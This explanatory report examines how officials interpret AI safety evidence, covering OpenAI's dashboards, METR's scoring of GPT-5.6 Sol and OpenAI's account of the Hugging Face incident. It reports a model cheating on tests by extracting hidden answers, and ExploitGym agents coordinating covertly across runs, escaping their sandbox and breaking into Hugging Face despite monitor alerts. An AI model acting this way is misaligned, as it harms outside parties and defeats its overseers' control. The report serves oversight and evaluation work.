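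Developers in industry said their companies needed safety evaluations for important decisions but relied on internal methods, including red-teaming, product usage records, and user feedback, rather than published benchmarks. A regulator who sees only public benchmark scores may therefore be judging a model on different evidence than the company that released it used.

Two of the five doubted that the scores meant much. One saw no clear consequence of a good or bad result, except that a company could say "oh, my product is okay". The other worried that benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety.

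Benchmarks also go out of date, because companies may train new models on the questions once they are public and because the harms that matter change. One developer estimated an expiry date for each set of questions and updated his benchmark regularly. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, partly because updating was expensive and they had little incentive. Officials who read a score would do well to check when the questions were written.

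It also matters who decided what counts as harmful. A developer working on mental health found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree, and he organised training sessions and several rounds of labelling to reach a consensus. Another developer thought that benchmarks should record such disagreement, because things like stereotypes differ between countries. A claim that "95% of responses were safe" (an invented figure) could hide a lot of disagreement about which responses were safe.

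The sample was very small: five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media. The participants' benchmarks covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so developers of tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons might have more contact with companies and governments. Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body such as NIST could collect information on how people use benchmarks and pass it to developers. If the body also collected examples of misreadings, developers could rewrite the parts that confuse officials.

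### Politicians and unwelcome figures

In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017) tested whether politicians read figures correctly when the figures conflict with their views. They invited all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, and 954 took part. The councillors first said whether they thought public bodies or private companies provide better services, a long-running dispute in Danish politics. Later in the survey, the researchers showed some of them a table like this one and told them it was fictitious.

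| School | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| Public school | 107 | 32 |
| Private school | 47 | 9 |

Some councillors had to say whether a public or a private school performed better. The public school had more satisfied parents, but a larger share of the private school's parents were satisfied, 84% against 77%. (The article gives the public school's figure as 75%, which doesn't match its table.) Other councillors saw the same numbers with the labels swapped, or with the schools named only A and B. A parallel experiment used satisfaction with road maintenance.

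| What the councillors saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Suppliers named A and B | 73–77% |
| Public and private labels, with a result that fitted the councillor's views | 84–98% |
| Public and private labels, with a result that strongly conflicted with the councillor's views | 38–61% |

The last two rows are estimates for councillors with the most extreme opinions. When the suppliers had neutral names, opinions made no significant difference. With the labels, opinions clearly mattered in three of the four comparisons, and the effect in the fourth was in the same direction.

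The task may have made the bias easier to see. The larger school seems better at a quick look at the counts, and a reader has to work out the shares to discover the mistake. Councillors who liked their first impression had little reason to do so. A similar pattern appeared among 1,006 Danish citizens who took the same survey, and their results did not differ significantly from the councillors' results.

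A third experiment tested whether more evidence would help. The councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after injuries, using results for one, three or five types of treatment. The same provider did better on every treatment, by about the same margin. When the private provider was better, councillors who strongly favoured private services were right an estimated 77% of the time with results for one treatment and 92% with results for five. Among those who strongly favoured public services, the figure fell from about 49% to 42%, which could be due to chance.

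Extra evidence therefore mainly helped those who already agreed with it. The finding that it widened the gap is less certain, because the increase was statistically clear only when there were five rows and the private provider was better. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that a longer briefing will persuade a sceptical minister.

Baekgaard and colleagues think the councillors were defending their opinions, but they consider other explanations. Some may have drawn on their existing beliefs about public and private schools, which would be reasonable in real life, although the question told them to use only the table. Others may have used the label as a shortcut. The survey had no "don't know" option and nothing depended on the answers, so some councillors may have treated a factual question as a chance to state an opinion, and they might be more careful with a real contract.

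If AI becomes a partisan subject, a company's name or the phrase "open-weight model" could affect readers as the word "private" did in the Danish study. One possible safeguard is to use neutral names, as the study did with some groups. A civil servant could show a minister results for "model A" and "model B" and ask for a judgement before revealing which is which. This would work only for comparisons, and it is unclear whether the minister would keep that judgement after learning the names, because nobody in the study learned them afterwards. A briefing should also include the percentages.

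Asking people to justify their interpretation is another option. It has reduced several kinds of bias in other experiments, but Baekgaard and colleagues note that these mostly tested students and ordinary citizens. This may work less well on politicians. According to *Biased by Design?*, a summary of later research, they resist efforts to reduce such biases more than the public does and are more likely to double down on their beliefs. Dahlmann and Petersen, two of the Danish researchers, are more hopeful about the long run. They argue in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that few politicians can keep their credibility if they deny clear evidence for years, though a decision about releasing a model may not leave that much time.

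### Formats that make officials notice the size of an effect

Civil servants with no strong view on a programme can still misjudge how much it achieves. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies whose jobs involved evidence about programmes. Most held fairly senior grades. (A journal version of the study followed in 2024.)

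Each participant read about six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which each would be worth funding. The descriptions gave the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether the programme changed a final outcome or only an intermediate one, such as clicks on an advertisement for a health group. Toma and Bell combined these facts into a single measure. For instance, if a programme reaches 1,000,000 people, raises the chance of an intermediate outcome by 10 percentage points for one year, and 1 in 100 of those extra cases leads to the final outcome, its impact is

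1,000,000 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 1,000 person-years

They then estimated the elasticity of the officials' valuations, which is how strongly the valuations responded to impact. If one programme has *r* times the impact of another and the elasticity is *e*, an official values it about rᵉ times as much. With an elasticity of 1, an official would value a programme with 1,000 times the impact 1,000 times as much. The estimated elasticity was 0.33, so the official would value that programme only about 10 times as much.

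Two format changes raised it. One showed two versions of the same programme with different impacts side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", translated each possible price into a yearly cost per person helped. The last column of the table follows from the elasticities.

| Who took part and what they saw | Elasticity | Value of a programme with 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| Officials, one programme at a time | 0.33 | About 10 times as much |
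| Officials, two versions side by side | 0.59 | About 60 times as much |
| Officials, impact calculator | 0.53 | About 40 times as much |
| US public, one programme at a time | 0.21 | About 4 times as much |
| US public, both aids together | 0.60 | About 65 times as much |

Both aids worked mostly by lowering the value that officials gave to weak programmes. The side-by-side display helped officials see which of two versions was better, but they distinguished less well between the three lower levels of impact. Impact was the only difference between the two versions, which left officials little else to consider. Two AI models would differ in many other ways, so a comparison of their test results might not focus attention as well.

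The aids' benefit did not carry over to later programmes that officials assessed without them, so a dashboard would need to offer the comparison or calculation every time. Officials showed greater sensitivity when the programmes came from a familiar field, but not when they spent longer on the questions.

An elasticity below 1 isn't necessarily a mistake, because an official may have good reasons to value a small programme and the experiment has no correct price. Toma and Bell argue that difficulty must explain part of the result, because simpler formats would not change the answers of people who were just stating their preferences. That seems right, although displaying cost per person also suggests to readers that this is what they should care about. Only 13% of the people invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in evidence.

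A safety dashboard could include a similar calculator. If an agent misbehaves in 20 of 100,000 test runs and a company plans five million runs a month, the dashboard could show about 1,000 expected incidents a month, assuming the agent misbehaves as often in use as in testing.

### How officials respond to uncertain results

Specialists don't seem to lose much trust by stating a range, as Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found with the public, but officials may not use the range. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank on how people revise their beliefs after seeing results from studies of development programmes. Policymakers began with more optimistic expectations than researchers and the banks' practitioners, and were more certain of them, despite being less familiar with the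 programmes. Participants changed their minds more in response to good news and were relatively insensitive to the confidence intervals.

A simple model shows why the interval should matter. A reader who combines an earlier belief with a new result should end up at

w × new result + (1 − w) × earlier belief, where w = b² / (b² + s²)

Here *b* is the standard deviation of the reader's earlier belief, and *s* is the standard error of the new result. Suppose a regulator believes that a monitor catches 80% of harmful cases, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a test then finds 60%. If the standard error is 5 points, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, *w* is 0.8, and the new estimate should be 64%. If the standard error is 20 points, the interval runs from about 21% to 99%, *w* is 0.2, and the estimate should fall only to 76%. A regulator who ignores the interval would make the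 same revision in both cases. Printing what each result implies for someone who starts from a stated belief might help, but the experiments above did not test this.

The preference for good news could also affect how officials interpret AI tests. A clean test is good news to a minister who hopes to approve a model, so it might change the minister's mind more than it should.

Nakajima (2021) had education policymakers in US state and local agencies choose between research studies. They preferred larger studies and studies from places like their own, but had no preference between experiments and observational studies. Officials reading AI evidence might similarly prefer a benchmark with 10,000 questions to a much smaller uplift study, even though only the uplift study includes a comparison group. Whoever writes the briefing would have to explain why the comparison group matters.

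Research in Brazil is more encouraging. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2019), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found that mayors and other municipal officials would pay to learn the results of evaluations and revised their beliefs when they learned them. According to Columbia Business School, the 900 officials in this experiment would pay about $36 on average for the results of a study of an early childhood programme. Hjort and colleagues also found, in a second experiment, that telling mayors about research on a simple policy raised the share of municipalities that adopted it by 10 percentage points.

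The results may differ from those in Denmark because of the subject. The Brazilian officials had no strong opinion of the childhood programme beforehand, while the Danish councillors were reading about one of the main disputes in local politics. If so, specialists have a better chance of informing ministers about an AI risk before the parties have taken sides on it.

### Advice on briefing policymakers

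In the talk *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Wei, a fellow at the research organisation RAND who briefs governments, recommends that testers start by picking capabilities that policymakers care about and can act on, then balance realism against cost. Cost and realism both increase from multiple-choice questions to open questions, long tasks and uplift studies.

Wei assumes a busy policymaker may have about a minute to read a single page. He recommends including an executive summary, a concrete account of the risk behind the score, and a link to risk thresholds and possible policies. Thresholds also guard against danger building up gradually while each new model seems only slightly more capable than the last. He cites no tests of this advice, but some of the studies above are relevant to it.

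| Wei's advice | Closest evidence | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a short summary | Gleaves and Broniatowski found that a "bottom line" text helped people separate clear cases but not ambiguous ones | Online crowdworkers |
| Turn the score into a concrete risk | Toma and Bell found that a cost per person made valuations more sensitive to impact | US federal employees |
| Give an overview of many models | Toma and Bell found that comparing two versions of a programme helped | US federal employees |
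| Connect the result to a risk threshold | None | – |
| Connect the result to policymakers' existing concerns | No direct test; Baekgaard and colleagues found that existing opinions distorted how people read figures | Danish councillors and citizens |
| Name the policies that could help | No direct test; Toma and Bell report that officials often don't know how to turn evidence into action | US federal employees |

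The advice to turn a score into a concrete risk has the best support from studies of officials, though those studies did not use AI results. Thresholds deserve a separate test because they may mislead readers in a new way. A model just below a threshold and one far below it can both appear as "below", and a director may assume that either is safe.

Wei's goal is also slightly different from understanding. He asks whether a result would "activate policymaker attention and action", and a briefing can do that even if the reader misunderstands the evidence. Tying a result to a minister's existing concerns will probably get it read, but the Danish results suggest that those concerns may also affect how the minister interprets it. Tests of Wei's format should therefore ask readers what they think the result establishes as well as what they would do about it.

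### The missing test of office-holders

None of these studies gave legislators, regulators or board members real AI safety results and scored their understanding. The earlier experiments on explanations, model internals, probabilities and AI advice didn't either. It is therefore unknown how many ministers would misread a system card, and the number can't be inferred from crowdworkers' error rates.

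Given the existing studies, it is risky to assume that officials make fewer mistakes than the public. Danish councillors were about as biased as other citizens. US officials were somewhat more sensitive to impact than the public, but the difference could be due to chance, and the same kinds of aid helped both groups. Experiments on lay people are therefore a reasonable way to choose which formats to try first on officials. They are a weaker guide when the task draws on skills that officials learn on the job. A financial regulator who reads risk models every week may understand a false-positive rate much better than a crowdworker does.

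Officials rarely decide alone. They can question the specialist, ask a colleague to check a number, or take another week. Toma and Bell note that real funding decisions can take months or years and involve other people. Advisers might catch many of the errors that individuals make in a survey, but they might also introduce errors if they share the official's opinions or simplify the evidence too much. An experiment that tests officials one at a time would miss both effects.

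In a simple direct test, researchers could give officials extracts from a real system card in randomly assigned formats and ask what the results do and do not establish. They could ask, for example, whether 300 tests without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 (they don't). *What policymakers want* (2026) describes a related method in which participants compare pairs of programmes and say which, if any, they would recommend for a pilot or full use. The researchers vary the type of study, the sample size and other details to see which affect the choice. The same method could be used to test whether it matters to officials that a safety result comes from the developer or an outside evaluator, or that it includes a range.

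Recruitment would be the main difficulty. At the 13% response rate of the US federal study, researchers would need to invite about 1,540 officials to get 200, and there may not be that many people who regulate frontier AI. Researchers could start with legislative staff, local politicians or directors of companies that buy AI systems, and include a few specialists to check that the questions are fair.

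## Published safety reports, dashboards and alerts in use

Many of the safety reports and dashboards that ministers and directors would have to read are public. Those from 2025 and 2026 contain many accurate figures that are easy to misread, because a headline number can depend on choices that its publisher explains elsewhere. OpenAI has also described how its staff handled real alerts in the weeks before its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

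### OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub

In May 2025 OpenAI launched the Safety Evaluations Hub, a public dashboard that let readers compare test results for several of its models. OpenAI intended to keep the Hub up to date, unlike a system card, which describes a model at launch. The Hub describes four kinds of test: forbidden requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), factual errors, and conflicting instructions. eWeek reported the scores soon after the launch.

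| Test | What counts as success | Scores in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | The reply is not unsafe | 0.99 for most models |
| Harmless requests | The model helps instead of refusing | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Jailbreaks from published research (StrongReject) | The reply is not unsafe | 0.23 to 0.85 |
| Jailbreaks written by human testers | The reply is not unsafe | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | The answer is correct | 0.09 to 0.59 |
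| A developer's instructions conflict with a user's | The model follows the developer | 0.15 to 0.77 |

A score of 0.99 on forbidden requests means that a grading program found 99% of the model's replies to a fixed set of such requests acceptable under OpenAI's policy. It doesn't measure how the model responds to someone determined to trick it, and scores on StrongReject, which tests this, were much lower. Readers also need the row for harmless requests to judge whether the model is useful, because a model that refused every request would score 1.00 on the forbidden ones and 0 on the harmless ones.

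Rounding matters more near the top of the scale. A score shown as 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, or between 15 and 5 unsafe replies per 1,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores to three decimal places. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.995 and its predecessor o3 scored 0.985. OpenAI describes the two models' jailbreak results as generally on par, although o3 failed three times as often on these prompts. That gap could be due to chance if the test used few prompts. With 200 prompts, for example, o3 would have failed three times and gpt-5-thinking once.

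The scoring rule can also change while the name of the test stays the same. In the Hub, OpenAI's models scored at most 0.85 on StrongReject, but three months later, every score under that name in the GPT-5 system card was at least 0.93, including the older GPT-4o's. For the Hub, OpenAI scored each prompt only against the 10% of jailbreak techniques that worked best on it. The system card's description of the test does not mention that restriction, and a change in this rule probably explains much of the difference. A director comparing the two documents could easily conclude that OpenAI had almost solved jailbreaks in those three months.

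In the system card, OpenAI also called the standard test of forbidden requests "relatively saturated", because recent models scored so close to the maximum that the test could no longer show small improvements. OpenAI planned to stop publishing its results and introduced a harder set based on longer conversations. On threatening hate speech in the harder set, o4-mini scored 0.724, a failure rate of about 28%. OpenAI chose these conversations to be difficult, so that rate does not show how often such requests succeed in ordinary use.

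The Hub's present state is unclear. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an online tutorial available in February 2026, describes a later version with both the old test and the harder one. By September, OpenAI's main safety page was directing readers to a separate "deployment safety hub", according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' web pages. In November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* listed system cards and updates for individual models. These documents explain more than a dashboard does, but a regulator comparing models has to find the same test in several of them and check that the scoring has not changed.

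OpenAI had warned readers of the Hub that it showed only a "subset" of its tests and a "snapshot" of safety, to be read alongside the system cards. Even in the system cards, a single number can mislead. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini answered similar shares of the questions correctly (22% and 24%), but gpt-5-thinking-mini gave false answers to 26%, compared with 75% for o4-mini. The newer model apparently declined to answer most of the questions it couldn't get right, which is a large improvement for anyone who might act on a false answer.

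### Results before and after safeguards

Companies reduce the risk from a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by adding software that blocks them. Test results therefore depend on which safeguards were in place. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, reviewed the safety disclosures of leading AI companies and found that they rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards. The companies also lacked standard test methods, and many of their results were too vague to inform policy.

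Suppose that without safeguards, model A gives useful answers to 70% of dangerous questions and model B to 4%, while with safeguards each answers 2% (the figures are invented). A minister who sees only the results with safeguards will think the models are equally safe, although model A is far more dangerous if someone steals it or gets around the safeguards. If the minister sees only the results without safeguards, they may ban a product that is hard to misuse in practice.

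The review dates from March 2025, before California's SB 53, so companies may disclose more now. Readers can still easily misunderstand what "without safeguards" covers. In a document on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI says it tested the "base model, without system-level safeguards". The tests therefore ran without separate blocking software, but the model had presumably still been through safety training. Researchers often use "base model" for a model that hasn't had that training, so even a specialist might be unsure.

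OpenAI published a similarly ambiguous result with GPT-6 Astra. The company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether Astra also ran without those safeguards. The 0% is also stronger evidence if there were many trials, since 50 trials with no violations would still be compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

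Bowen and colleagues want a law that requires companies to give approved government bodies both sets of results, using standard methods, and sets minimum requirements for what companies tell the public. This would help most with models that companies use internally, where some safeguards may be switched off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without the safeguards in OpenAI's customer products. OpenAI later tested models on similar tasks and found that its normal product set-up could reduce their tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold. A board that had seen only the product figures would have badly underestimated the risk inside the company.

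### METR's three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. Its headline figure is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines this as the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The figure doesn't measure how long the model can keep working.

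METR (2026) could not settle on a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depends on how METR counts cheating attempts, and the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Approximate working time for a person |
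|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | A day and a half |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Nearly two weeks |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range | Nearly seven weeks or more |

The rule for counting cheating greatly affects the result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three of six) if the testers exclude the tasks where it cheated, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so each rule gives a different time horizon. Excluding the cheating also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the middle estimate is so wide.

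METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which seems reasonable for someone who wants to know what work the model can do properly. But the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low if the model was able to solve some of those tasks without cheating, or too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems at software and research tasks, and did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. A reader who remembers only one of the numbers therefore remembers the least reliable part of the report but not its conclusion.

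Readers could just as easily misread what the report says about the model's behaviour. METR found the cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. By that reasoning, a director whose dashboard showed monthly incidents falling from 40 to 2 should check whether the monitor could still catch them before treating the fall as an improvement.

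OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it did not change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of unfamiliar games in which an AI system has to discover the rules and goals for itself. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls, among other things, what information carries over between steps. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations so that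 earlier work isn't lost.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, three of which appear below.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI used the best result, 99.9%, on its launch page.

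News coverage then compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own reporters made the comparison without mentioning the difference in harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about 8 times Sol's score rather than 13 times. ARC Prize had published both of Astra's results in the same table on launch day. Technology journalists misread a number whose explanation was freely available, but an error at one outlet doesn't show how common the mistake was among readers.

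Five weeks earlier, Bigio and Sanders had reported in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. They argued that these settings match how people use the company's products, and that benchmarks always measure "less visible choices" as well as the model. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same minimal interface.

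The two organisations are answering different questions, so the score a decision-maker needs depends on the decision. Someone choosing between suppliers needs the Standard result, or results for every model run with its maker's recommended settings. A regulator worried about what skilled users could get a model to do should look at the higher score and assume that somebody may build a better harness.

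The percentage sign is misleading too. According to OpenAI, the score compares a model's efficiency with a human baseline, so Astra's 62.7% doesn't mean that it solved 62.7% of the games. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI says the average human tester would score about 48%. A minister who took the score as a pass rate would wrongly assume that people score 100%.

Several other figures on the launch page changed after publication. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of the page and found that Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, harness and run. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, looked in the system card for an explanation of OpenAI's internal test of false statements and found that the card omitted even the number of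 test items. Without that number, a reader can't tell how much the change matters. The difference between 4.2% and 2% could easily be due to chance with 200 items (about 8 errors and 4), but much less easily with 20,000 (840 and 400).

### Proposals for clearer reports

In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED) asks anyone who reports AI test results to state the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, what they measured and how, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold details that could help an attacker, and keep some test questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Governments and other trusted bodies could receive more information than the public.

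ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 might not be better. This warning is useful, but checking for overlap is only a rough test, because two models can have overlapping intervals and still differ clearly, especially if they answered the same questions and can be compared question by question. A report that ranks models should therefore give an interval for the difference between their scores.

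Other people have proposed or adopted narrower remedies, each aimed at a particular mistake.

| Proposal | What readers would get | Mistake it might prevent |
|---|---|---|
| ISED's list | Purpose, method, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | Treating 83% and 87% as a clear difference |
| Bowen and colleagues | Results before and after safeguards | Mistaking a well-guarded model for a harmless one |
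| ARC Prize | Scores from both harnesses, with labels | Comparing 99.9% with 7.8% |
| Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, quoted by TNW | A note of what changed whenever a company revises a figure | Comparing results from different test conditions |

ISED cites no test of whether readers understand reports better when evaluators follow its list, and the other proposals also rest on argument rather than experiments with readers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already explains the two harnesses, so its format would be easy to test. Researchers could show officials the Astra and Sol scores with and without the labels and ask them how much better Astra is.

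Fuller disclosure may not be enough. METR's post already contains most of what ISED asks for, including intervals, the scoring rule and OpenAI's right of review, and ARC Prize was also open about its harnesses. But people can quote a score in a headline or a minister's briefing without its explanation. Putting the condition in the same phrase as the score, as in "62.7% with the standard harness", would make it harder to leave out. It would also suit a minister with one minute to read, who is unlikely to finish a report that covers every item on ISED's list.

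ISED also expects evaluators to make more use of report templates, and links to one from the US government's AI standards centre. A shared template would let a regulator find the same information in the same place in every report. ISED wants templates to stay flexible, because rigid ones could encourage companies to tailor their models to known tests.

### How companies respond to outside findings

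In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies and governments had responded to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

| Group of findings | Number |
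|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |
| Adverse findings with documented use in policy | 40 of 211 |
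| Cases of policy use that involved binding action | 1 |

The study counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a problem privately would count as not having responded. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 problems without a documented response, the share without a response would be 43% instead of 86%. The study can't show how often that happened. Confidential evaluations like METR's give companies plenty of opportunity to respond in private. Companies also had less time to document responses to the latest findings.

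The 86% figure is therefore good evidence that outsiders usually can't verify a company's response to findings, but weaker evidence that companies ignore them. A director can check more than the public can, because she can ask management for a list of adverse findings and the action taken on each. Management should also record which findings it decided not to act on and why.

The count doesn't measure comprehension either, because a company may understand a finding perfectly and still consider the risk too small, the fix too expensive or the test unrealistic. People who develop AI products have said that bad benchmark scores can end a project, so companies do act on some results. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those in sectors such as food, drugs and transport. These procedures would require a company to respond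 even if it understood the finding and preferred not to act on it.

### The alerts before the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and were looking for the solutions online. In a technical report, OpenAI describes several earlier signs of trouble, including that agents in separate runs had been leaving one another messages since May on an internal server meant to supply software packages.

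| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's account of May doesn't describe any action |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the server as a message board and a stepping stone to other machines | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
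| 5 July | An alert followed the server's failure. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control | They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked known weaknesses. Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on the server | Responders investigated, linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and stopped the test |

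The attack on Hugging Face happened between the last two alerts. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents after it found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

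The decision on 27 June is the closest to the situation of the person on night duty. The responders were security staff, so they knew more than most non-specialists would, and they got the facts right. In its account of that day, OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to let the test continue. The alert may have looked normal, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking. Staff may also have trusted the barriers around the test, or had no rule for when to stop a test. The published facts fit all of these explanations.

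According to OpenAI, the message board and what it meant "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" when responders dealt with the server's failure on 5 and 6 July. This was a failure to escalate, since another team had seen the board in May and responders had identified it on 27 June.

The staff on 27 June probably also failed to understand what they saw. They could describe what the agents were doing, so they would have passed a recall test, but they may not have seen the implication that agents in supposedly separate runs were cooperating, so one agent's discovery could help all the others. In fuzzy-trace theory's terms, they had the details but perhaps took "a hacking test is behaving like one" as the gist. They may instead have seen the danger and thought the test was worth the risk, in which case the problem was judgement.

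A clearer alert would help people understand the problem, for example by stating that agents from different runs were exchanging messages and that the test did not allow this. It would do little to stop the information from staying with the wrong team. For that, a company needs a rule about who must hear about such an alert, and how soon, even if the person on duty thinks it is harmless.

Stopping the run briefly on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI interrupted the agents on 5 July, repaired the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests two days later, but on 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. Recognising that the agents were cooperating might have mattered more, because it would have given staff a reason not to restart the tests until they had dealt with the message board.

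OpenAI says that some early signals could have led to a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". The three or four alerts that mattered are easy to identify in hindsight, but staff had to judge each one as it arrived. OpenAI's account of these weeks doesn't include the number of similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, dismissing one that mattered was an understandable mistake, because repeated false alarms wear people down, but the decision is harder to defend if there were only a few.

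The account also comes from the company whose staff made the decisions. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, but METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that assessed the incident, examined the models' behaviour. The evidence for what staff knew, and when, therefore comes largely from OpenAI. Its admission that on-call staff let the test continue is fairly credible because it is embarrassing. Its statement that leaders did not know about the message board warrants more caution because it partly excuses them.

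The dates also show that a good monitor does not guarantee a good response. On 26 June, METR cited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internally deployed models as one reason for reassurance. A day later, a monitoring tool in the research environment worked as intended, but the test continued. A regulator who reads that a company has "extensive monitoring" should ask what happened after the last ten serious alerts.

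After the attack, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, shut down the internal research model that had mainly driven the attack, along with related models, and removed the server from its research environment. Its longer-term plan includes stronger security, better alerts, closer monitoring of models' reasoning text and more centralised incident response. OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" system, in which one model checks another's risky actions, on records of the attack, and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate, so staff could face a great many new alerts, and they already had one on 27 June.

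The centralised process more directly addresses the failure to escalate, because a single team would be more likely to connect what one group saw in May with what another found in June. That team will still need to decide which alerts justify stopping a test. OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to model misbehaviour during training and testing when it published the report.
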